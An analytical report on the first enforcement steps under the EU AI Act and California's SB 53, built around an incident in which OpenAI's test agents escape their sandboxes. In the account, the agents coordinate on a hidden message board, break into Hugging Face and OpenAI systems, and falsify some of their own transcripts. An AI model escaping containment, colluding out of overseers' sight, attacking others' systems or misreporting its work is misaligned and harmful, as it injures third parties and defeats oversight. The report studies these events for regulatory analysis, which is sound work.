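# First enforcement decisions under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

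## The two laws and the incident that tested both

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The AI Act covers many kinds of AI and deals with these models in only one chapter, while SB 53 is almost entirely about them. Each law gives a public authority the power to punish companies that break its rules, and 2026 was the first year in which either authority held that power. In July of that year, AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, escaped from a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both authorities had to decide how to respond with almost no enforcement experience.

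### The AI Act's rules for model providers

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models sets rules for their providers, the companies that develop the models and place them on the EU market. A GPAI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

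Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable GPAI models, to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the risks as cyberattacks, models that escape human control, incidents with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological material, harmful manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. Most of the big developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them a framework for showing that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

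The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Their duties under the model chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which covers fines, did not take effect then, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

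Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027, under the transitional rule described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but left model providers' duties and the power to fine them in place.

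### SB 53

SB 53 binds frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several of its duties fall only on a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, contains these main duties:

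- A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. That means a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A large one must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
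- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- A large developer must send the same office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months.
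- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own framework. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

The law also protects employees who report such risks. The Office of Emergency Services collects the reports, but the Attorney General enforces the duties. Since 1 January 2026, he has been able to sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for larger companies.

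### What companies learn from a first decision

A statutory maximum shows the most a breach can cost a company, but not how likely the authority is to notice the breach, act on it, or seek anything near the maximum. Lawyers can estimate these likelihoods for an established regulator from its past cases. A new regulator has none, so its first few responses are far more informative than the sums involved would suggest. If a provider reports an incident late and the authority sends a letter and closes the file, every other provider can expect a late report to lead to a few weeks of correspondence.

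Credibility here is how strongly regulated companies expect a breach to bring a sanction that hurts them. Because it rests on expectations, a regulator can lose it without any change in the law. Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to sanction a breach it knows of. A regulator that has not heard of a breach, or is still collecting documents, is not forbearing, although the three situations can look the same from outside for months. Forbearance can be sensible policy, because a company that expects punishment for whatever it discloses may disclose less, but the company's competitors see only that the breach went unpunished.

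Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that how the Commission enforces the rules in its first three to six months will probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI was one of the organisations behind a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers, so this is an advocate's forecast, but it can be checked against the history of other regulators. A Commission official, also speaking to Soares, described a gentler start through "constructive dialogue" with providers.

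### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two fullest accounts of what happened to it date from 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a similar organisation.

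In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It used fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to reach the internet or the other agents.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. When the agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know the agents had been using it to exchange messages. The security team closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed.

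By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents combined this kind of access with previously unknown software flaws to run code on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. From 13 to 19 July agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

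Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection on 20 July. The company admitted its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

The Commission's enforcement powers began twelve days later. Model providers' duties already applied at the time of the intrusion, but the Commission could not yet fine them, so a European fine for the events of July alone would invite a dispute about timing. The EU law also fits the incident poorly because it binds companies through the models they place on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage, with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in a lesser role. California had neither problem,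 because SB 53 had been in force for six months and requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

### What the reports established

OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to training that had rewarded shortcuts and to a test that offered no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. METR found that they went on to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed it would also check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the intrusion gained them nothing.

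The same assumption led agents to research how to falsify the transcripts of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This could matter in California, where AGORA's text of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

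OpenAI's conduct probably matters more to a regulator than the agents' reasoning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI already had tools that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so the July version might have done worse. It later found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls could make its models over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure in this test.

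METR's report cannot confirm any of that. OpenAI limited the report's scope to 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network and the company's response. The three researchers spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. Their only compensation was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and they stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. The public evidence on what the agents did that week is therefore fairly strong. The evidence on why nobody stopped them comes mostly from OpenAI, so an authority will need the company's internal documents to prove a lapse.

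### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and paused part of its training of models for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

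It is hard to credit either law with these changes. OpenAI announced them only two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August. California did not sue the company until November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Fear of the authorities may have played some part. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states, not including California, had told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could run them in a controlled way. But OpenAI also had its own reasons, including the upcoming release of a more capable model, Astra.

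The Decoder reported similar escapes at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and dozens of further incidents that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Commission knew of cases at companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

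Other developers therefore have good reason to watch what happens to OpenAI. To work out what they will conclude, we need to judge the two authorities' early responses, compare them with other regulators' first years, and use both to forecast what Brussels and California will do next.

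## How to judge whether an early decision is credible

A company considering skipping a safety test or reporting an incident late can compare what it would save with what the breach would probably cost. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, built an economic theory of law-breaking on this comparison, in which people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way.

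### The expected cost of a breach

The probable cost of a breach, or expected sanction, is a product of four terms:

expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction × discount for delay

The size of a sanction should include everything it costs the company. An order that delays a model's release might cost far more than a fine. If a court later reduces a fine, only the reduced amount counts.

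The fine is discounted because money paid in six years matters less to a company than money paid now. The discount factor for a fine paid after t years is 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual rate at which the company discounts the future. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that large companies mention in calls with analysts and found that they average three percentage points above the companies' cost of capital. A company with a 9 percent cost of capital would therefore use a rate of about 12 percent.

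Suppose, for illustration, that a breach has an 80 percent chance of being detected. One regulator fines €300 million in one detected case out of twenty, after six years. The expected fine is €12 million (€300 million × 0.8 × 0.05), or about €6.1 million after discounting for the delay. A second regulator fines €15 million in seven detected cases out of ten, after one year. Its expected fine is €8.4 million, or €7.5 million after discounting. The company has more to fear from the second regulator, even though its fine is one-twentieth of the size.

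Without the delay, the first regulator would be the bigger threat. But the low probability of its large fine weakens the threat much more than the delay does. Waiting six years cuts the fine's value by about half, while a one-in-twenty chance of being fined cuts it by 95 percent. For a fast-growing AI developer, delay may not help, because the EU's limit on fines of 3 percent of turnover can rise faster than the discount rate. Neither regulator would deter a company that stood to gain €20 million from the breach.

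People seem to respond more to the chance of a sanction than to its size, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. NSI (2024), a research company, reviewed the evidence on deterrence and ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin narrows likelihood to the chance of getting caught, but stresses that something unpleasant has to follow. In one field trial he describes, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay got people to pay overdue court fines. This research is about individuals, many of them offenders, and a company with a legal department may calculate more coolly.

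### How companies learn from action and silence

With no past cases to go by, companies have to infer how often a new regulator punishes the breaches it finds. A simple model, again with illustrative numbers, shows how quickly their estimates might change.

Suppose companies think a new regulator is equally likely to be active or passive. After a lapse becomes public, an active regulator has a 0.6 probability of imposing a penalty, or an order that costs the company something, within a year. For a passive regulator, the probability is 0.1. If a year passes without either measure, companies should revise their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The probability of a year without action is 0.4 for an active regulator and 0.9 for a passive one, so the probability that the regulator is active falls from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45), or about 0.31.

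The table shows how this belief changes under several histories, assuming a new public lapse each year. The last column gives the chance of action on the next lapse, which a company would put into the formula for the expected sanction.

| What companies have seen | Belief that the regulator is active | Chance of action on the next lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One silent year | 0.31 | 0.25 |
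| Two silent years | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Action in the first year | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Action, then one silent year | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Action, then two silent years | 0.54 | 0.37 |

One enforcement action changes companies' belief about whether a regulator is active much more than one year without action does, because passive regulators rarely act, while active ones are often slow. But after two years without another action, that belief is almost back to its earlier level.

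Research on auditing describes a similar process. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) cites work by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou that links a lack of detections to a lower opinion of the monitor and then to escalating fraud. More intensive monitoring can even speed this up when the monitor is ineffective, presumably because finding nothing after a hard search is stronger evidence that the monitor can't detect fraud.

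The model is sensitive to how fast an active regulator can work. If most cases take an active regulator longer than a year, it might have a 0.2 probability of acting within the first year, compared with 0.05 for a passive one. With those figures, a year without action lowers the probability that the regulator is active only from 0.5 to 0.46. Interpreting a year without action in Brussels or California therefore requires knowing how long comparable regulators took with their first cases.

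The model also leaves out confidential work. The company under investigation knows the regulator is active, and its lawyers may talk to other companies' lawyers, but a rival or a journalist will probably count a year of interviews and document requests as silent. A year may also be silent because no company lapsed, so even an active regulator would have had nothing to act on.

Regulators can also change type. A new director, a budget cut or a change of government can turn an active regulator passive, so recent behaviour deserves more weight than old behaviour. A regulator that brings cases and loses them fits neither of the model's two categories, because willingness to act is different from the ability to win.

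### Five questions to ask of an early decision

Five questions help to establish how much a decision should change companies' expectations:

- How soon did it come? The clock should start when the authority learned of the lapse, because a delay before that reflects poor detection, which is a different weakness.
- Against whom? A case against a large developer with good lawyers and political friends shows more resolve than one against a small company that cannot afford to fight.
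- On which legal duty? Companies learn most about the duty that the authority actually enforced. A penalty for a late report says little about how it would treat a poor risk assessment, and a lawsuit under an older consumer law leaves the new statute untested.
- With what remedy? The comparison to make is with what the company would have done anyway. An order to adopt safeguards that it has already announced costs it almost nothing. A €15 million fine is less than 0.1 percent of a €20 billion turnover.
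- Does it survive in court? Until the appeals are over, companies can only guess at the final size of the sanction.

All five test whether a passive regulator would have done the same thing. Speeches, guidance and warning letters are easy to produce, and a passive regulator may like them more than an active one does because they make it look busy. The same is true of a settlement in which a company promises to keep doing what it already does. Announcing a large proposed fine is also easy if the authority can quietly reduce it later, and some early fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shrank before or after the authority issued them.

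A first formal request for information is weak evidence that a regulator is active. Suppose an active regulator would send one after a serious public incident with probability 0.9, and a passive one with probability 0.7. A request should then raise the probability that the regulator is active from 0.5 to only 0.56. The absence of a request would be a stronger sign that the regulator is passive, and should lower that probability to 0.25. A request also has practical value, because the authority will need the documents if it ever wants to prove a breach.

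An early decision is most credible when it creates difficulties that a regulator trying to avoid conflict would not take on. Publishing a reasoned decision gives the company something to attack in court. Suing a large developer ties up the authority's staff for years, and the authority may lose. Blocking a popular model brings complaints from its users.

### What one fine did to other paper mills

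The best measurement of how punishing one company affects others comes from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Twenty-three state agencies and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency regulated them. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two common pollutants and had to report those discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations even when the regulator did nothing about them.

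Authorities usually took no action in response to violations. The records contain 423 violations and 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. The authorities also took 44 formal steps without a fine, such as notices and administrative orders, and carried out 2,132 inspections.

Shimshack and Ward used a probit regression, which estimates how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a mill exceeded its limit for a pollutant in a given month. They included one variable for whether the regulator had fined any mill in its area during the previous year, and another for whether it had fined this particular mill. This let them separate the effect of the regulator's general reputation from the effect of a fine on the mill that paid it. They also corrected for the regulator inspecting the worst mills most often.

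The study measured the effect of each fine by comparing the violation rates that its model predicted for the state with and without the fine. On average, one fine reduced violations across the state by about 64 percent in the following year through reputation alone. Adding the specific effect on the fined mill raised the reduction only to 67 percent. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. The estimated effect of reputation fell to 27 percent in the second year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

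The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one, since a fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by only another 0.11 percent. The formal steps without a fine had no detectable effect, which supports the suspicion that companies give little weight to signals that take a regulator little effort to send. But there were only 44 such steps, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Large companies may, however, take an official letter more seriously than small ones do. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990, and found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions.

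The two-thirds figure deserves some caution even for paper mills, because the authorities did not hand out fines at random. An agency that started fining may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, and the mills may have been reacting to the whole change. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between states and for trends over time, but those controls would not fully remove the effect of a sudden local change in policy.

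The small number of AI developers is less of a barrier to applying these findings than it seems, because the average authority in the study supervised only about nine mills. News of a sanction would also reach every AI developer within hours. The fines that worked so well were tiny compared with those either new law allows, which suggests that the mills cared mainly about what a fine implied about future enforcement.

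Other differences are more serious. It was clear whether a mill had exceeded its monthly limit, but a developer can argue for years about whether it assessed a risk properly. Mills could break their limits every month, which gave them many small cases to learn from, while serious AI incidents are rarer and less alike. An AI developer may also gain far more from releasing a model early than a mill gained from polluting. Finally, the study measured the effect of one more fine from an established agency. A first fine from a new authority could teach companies more, because they know so little about that authority.

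The study also assumed that mills respond only to their own authority. The largest AI developers answer to both the EU and California, and a penalty from one may be little guide to how strictly the other will enforce its law. Together, these points make it likely that a first real sanction would have effects well beyond the company that paid it, but they give no reason to expect violations to fall by two-thirds.

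### Acting early or waiting for a sure case

If a regulator deters violations mainly through its reputation, a new regulator should want to build one quickly. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain why with a model of a chain store that has branches in many towns and faces a different potential rival in each. When a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war, which costs it more. In the last town, the store has no reputation left to protect, so it will share. The rival in the next-to-last town can work this out and opens too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so a threat to fight would not deter any rival.

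Kreps and Wilson then supposed that the rivals see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. Now even a store that hates price wars will fight early on, because giving way once would prove it weak and invite in every later rival. In one of their examples, the rivals start out believing there is a one-in-ten chance that the store enjoys price wars, and each rival would lose as much from a fight as it would gain if the store gave way. All but the last three rivals stay out, however many towns there are.

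A regulator's equivalent of the price war is a difficult first case. It takes staff time and uses up political goodwill, and the benefit comes later, when other companies decide not to break the rules. This is the logic behind calls from groups such as SaferAI for the Commission to use its powers early. But Kreps and Wilson also studied a version in which the store is unsure about its rival, so both have a reputation to protect. In that version, each may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first. A large AI developer that expects to deal with dozens of regulators has a similar reason to contest the first penalty to the end.

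The case for waiting depends on what happens when the regulator loses, and the usual cautionary example is the Commission's action against the chipmaker Intel. According to LexBlog, the Commission began investigating Intel in 2004 after complaints from its competitor AMD. In May 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position, partly by giving loyalty rebates to computer makers that bought its processors.

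The EU's General Court rejected Intel's challenge to the Commission's decision in 2014, but the higher Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the General Court annulled part of the decision and the entire fine. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*, 2024).

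Much of the dispute was about the technical question of whether a competitor as efficient as Intel could have survived the rebates. The Court of Justice confirmed that the General Court must examine any argument that could invalidate the Commission's answer, including arguments about the quality of its evidence. It also held that judges need not look for better reasoning to save the decision if the Commission had not set out that reasoning coherently itself. Courts might review an AI Office fine similarly if it depended on whether a developer's safety evaluation was good enough.

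After losing, the Commission paid Intel €515 million to settle a dispute over interest on the annulled fine (Crofts, 2025, *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest*). The courts had not annulled the Commission's findings on Intel's "naked" restrictions on the use of AMD's chips by HP, Acer and Lenovo, so in 2023 it imposed a new fine of €376 million for that conduct. *Microprocessors market* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the General Court upheld the new decision but reduced the fine to €237 million. The reduced fine, set 16 years after the original decision, is 22 percent of the original fine and less than half of what the Commission had paid Intel in interest.

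The Intel case supports patience less than it first appears to. The Commission investigated for about five years before it fined Intel, and it still lost most of the case. The fine may also have deterred abuse before it was overturned. From 2009 to 2022, other dominant companies had to consider a billion-euro penalty, which the General Court had upheld once. Nobody can say how much abuse the fine prevented, but it probably prevented more than an unfinished investigation would have.

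The finding on rebates was overturned, while the finding on restrictions against AMD's chips held through 16 years of litigation, because the two needed different kinds of proof. The rebates drew the Commission into a long argument about economics, but the restrictions were, in the General Court's words, openly anticompetitive.

A new AI regulator could therefore act early and still be fairly safe in court if it chose a narrow case. If a developer missed a reporting deadline, failed to publish a required document or gave a false answer to a formal question, judges would have little to reinterpret. Even a modest fine for such a violation, imposed on a large company within a year or so, would probably do more for the regulator's credibility than a huge one in the 2030s. But an early fine of this kind would mostly teach companies to file their paperwork on time. The regulator would eventually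 have to bring the kind of case that the Commission lost against Intel to convince companies that they can also be penalized for a careless risk assessment.

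## The Commission's powers over model providers and its first use of them

The AI Act gives the Commission the powers it needs to bring cases over either missing paperwork or careless safety work. In the first four months it used only the mildest, the power to ask questions. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in late August 2026 and put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. By early December it had announced no formal evaluation of a model, no order and no fine.

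### From a request to a recall

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and it does so through the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. A model developer therefore gains nothing by basing itself in a member state with a lenient regulator. National authorities handle most other AI systems.

Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out the procedure. The AI Office monitors whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but must give good reasons.

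Before it makes a formal demand, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional under the text in RGPD's *Article 91*. A dialogue can lead to a quick fix, but other companies will not see it. The Commission then has three formal powers short of a fine:

- Under Article 91, it can request the documents that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong answers, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.
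- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, either because the answers to a request were insufficient or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code or to the model's API, the interface through which other programs use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the rules on documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

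The provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering commitments. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, such as the right to be heard before the Commission acts against them.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The start of a formal evaluation would therefore be the clearest early sign that such an order is coming. The Commission can fine a provider without an evaluation, so it could in principle punish a breach of the safety duties based on documents alone.

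The Commission may find it hard to get those documents. When a company builds a chatbot or another AI system on its own model, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people about that system, according to Mondaq. The articles on models contain no such power. In a case about a model, the Commission therefore depends heavily on what the provider hands over, which makes the penalties for false answers important.

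### What the Commission can fine, and how much

The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four failures, and the Commission can fine a provider for any one of them:

- breaking one of the Act's rules for model providers
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has required under Article 93
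- withholding the access to a model that the Commission needs for an evaluation

The Commission could therefore fine a provider for a misleading answer about its security even if that security turned out to be adequate. In each case it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, so a case over the Hugging Face intrusion would probably depend on whether the company was negligent. The warning signs that an internal team noticed in May would then be evidence against it.

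The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Highest possible fine | Highest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
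| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine under the Act is therefore much heavier, relative to size, for a small developer than for a large one. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that the Act's fines depend on the turnover of the whole group. That makes the maximum very high for a company like Google or Microsoft, where AI models are only one part of the business. For a young AI company, the choice of year matters more. Article 101 refers to the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum fine for a company whose turnover grew from €20 billion to €60 billion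 during a long case would rise from €600 million to €1.8 billion. The company would then gain less from prolonging the case than the discounting formula suggests.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The judges can therefore raise or lower the fine, as well as uphold or annul it.

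### Older models and the Code of Practice

The transitional rule for older models applies to each model separately. Until August 2027, the Commission cannot punish a provider over a model it released in the EU on 1 August 2025, but since August 2026 it has been able to act on a model released two days later. Arab48 points out that readers therefore need to know which model a case concerns and when it came out before judging what the Commission has done.

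This rule should matter little for the most advanced models, because developers replace them often. It could matter a lot for smaller companies that still sell an older model. There may also be disputes about how much a developer can update an old model before it counts as a new one.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing the Code does not exempt a company from the law. Providers that have not signed, such as Meta, must show another way that they meet the same legal duties.

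Signatories get some leniency. The Commission promised to treat those that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith, but only until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Article 101 provides a more lasting benefit by requiring the Commission to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Nobody knows how large the reduction would be, since the Commission has yet to fine a model provider. A signatory that ignored its commitments might even do worse than a company that never made any, because the broken promise would be good evidence of negligence.

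### Who can report a breach

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office opened for outside reports. Any person or organisation can use the general complaint tool, but it covers AI systems and excludes model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A member of the public therefore cannot use it to complain that OpenAI has neglected its safety duties.

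Downstream providers, companies that build an AI system on someone else's model, can complain about breaches of those duties. They must show that they qualify and submit a signed, reasoned complaint. Being the victim of an attack does not qualify a company, so Hugging Face could complain this way only if it also builds a system on one of OpenAI's models. Downstream providers may hesitate to accuse a supplier by name when they depend on its model.

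The whistleblower tool looks more useful for a safety case. People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors, can use it to answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous. Since the AI Office cannot search a model developer's premises, an employee with internal messages may be its best chance of learning that the developer's official answer was false.

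### The requests of August 2026

Published accounts differ on the date of the Commission's first requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to Monday, 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week". The same day, Borak (2026) quoted a spokesman as saying that the requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

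The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote that weekend, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission confirmed the figure to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). So 24 August is the date to use when measuring how fast the Commission acted.

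The requests dealt with two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security practices. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they protected their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

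The other subject was copyright. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the EU's copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Other reports apply the figure of 30 to all the requests together, so the number of companies that had to answer safety questions is unclear and may be quite small.

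Virkkunen also said that some providers received no formal request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months and did not need to ask. Formal requests thus went partly to companies that had been slow to cooperate, which gives others a modest reason to answer the AI Office's informal emails. It is also hard to draw conclusions from the list of recipients, because a company might have avoided a request by having excellent safety practices or by being good at talking to officials.

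### What a "simple" request requires

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. This is a technical term in some areas of EU law. In those areas, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can punish it for giving a false answer. The company must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules on the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

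Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes no such distinction. According to Blue Note Logic's *Article 91*, a provider must supply what the Commission asks for by the deadline. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A provider must therefore answer even a request with "simple" in its title.

However, the Commission seems willing to give companies a second chance. Euractiv reported that the Commission could send a new request to a company that did not reply, and that the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too. This appears to match the procedure for simple requests in other fields. A provider that stayed silent in September would probably have received a second, sterner request before any penalty. On either reading of the law, though, the Commission could have fined a provider straight away for a false or misleading answer.

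### What followed by December

Nobody appears to have tested the point, because all the companies replied. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying on a visit to Lisbon in November that the Commission had received all the answers and was analysing them. The replies show that the companies took the letter seriously, but the answers may have been incomplete, and the Commission has published none of them.

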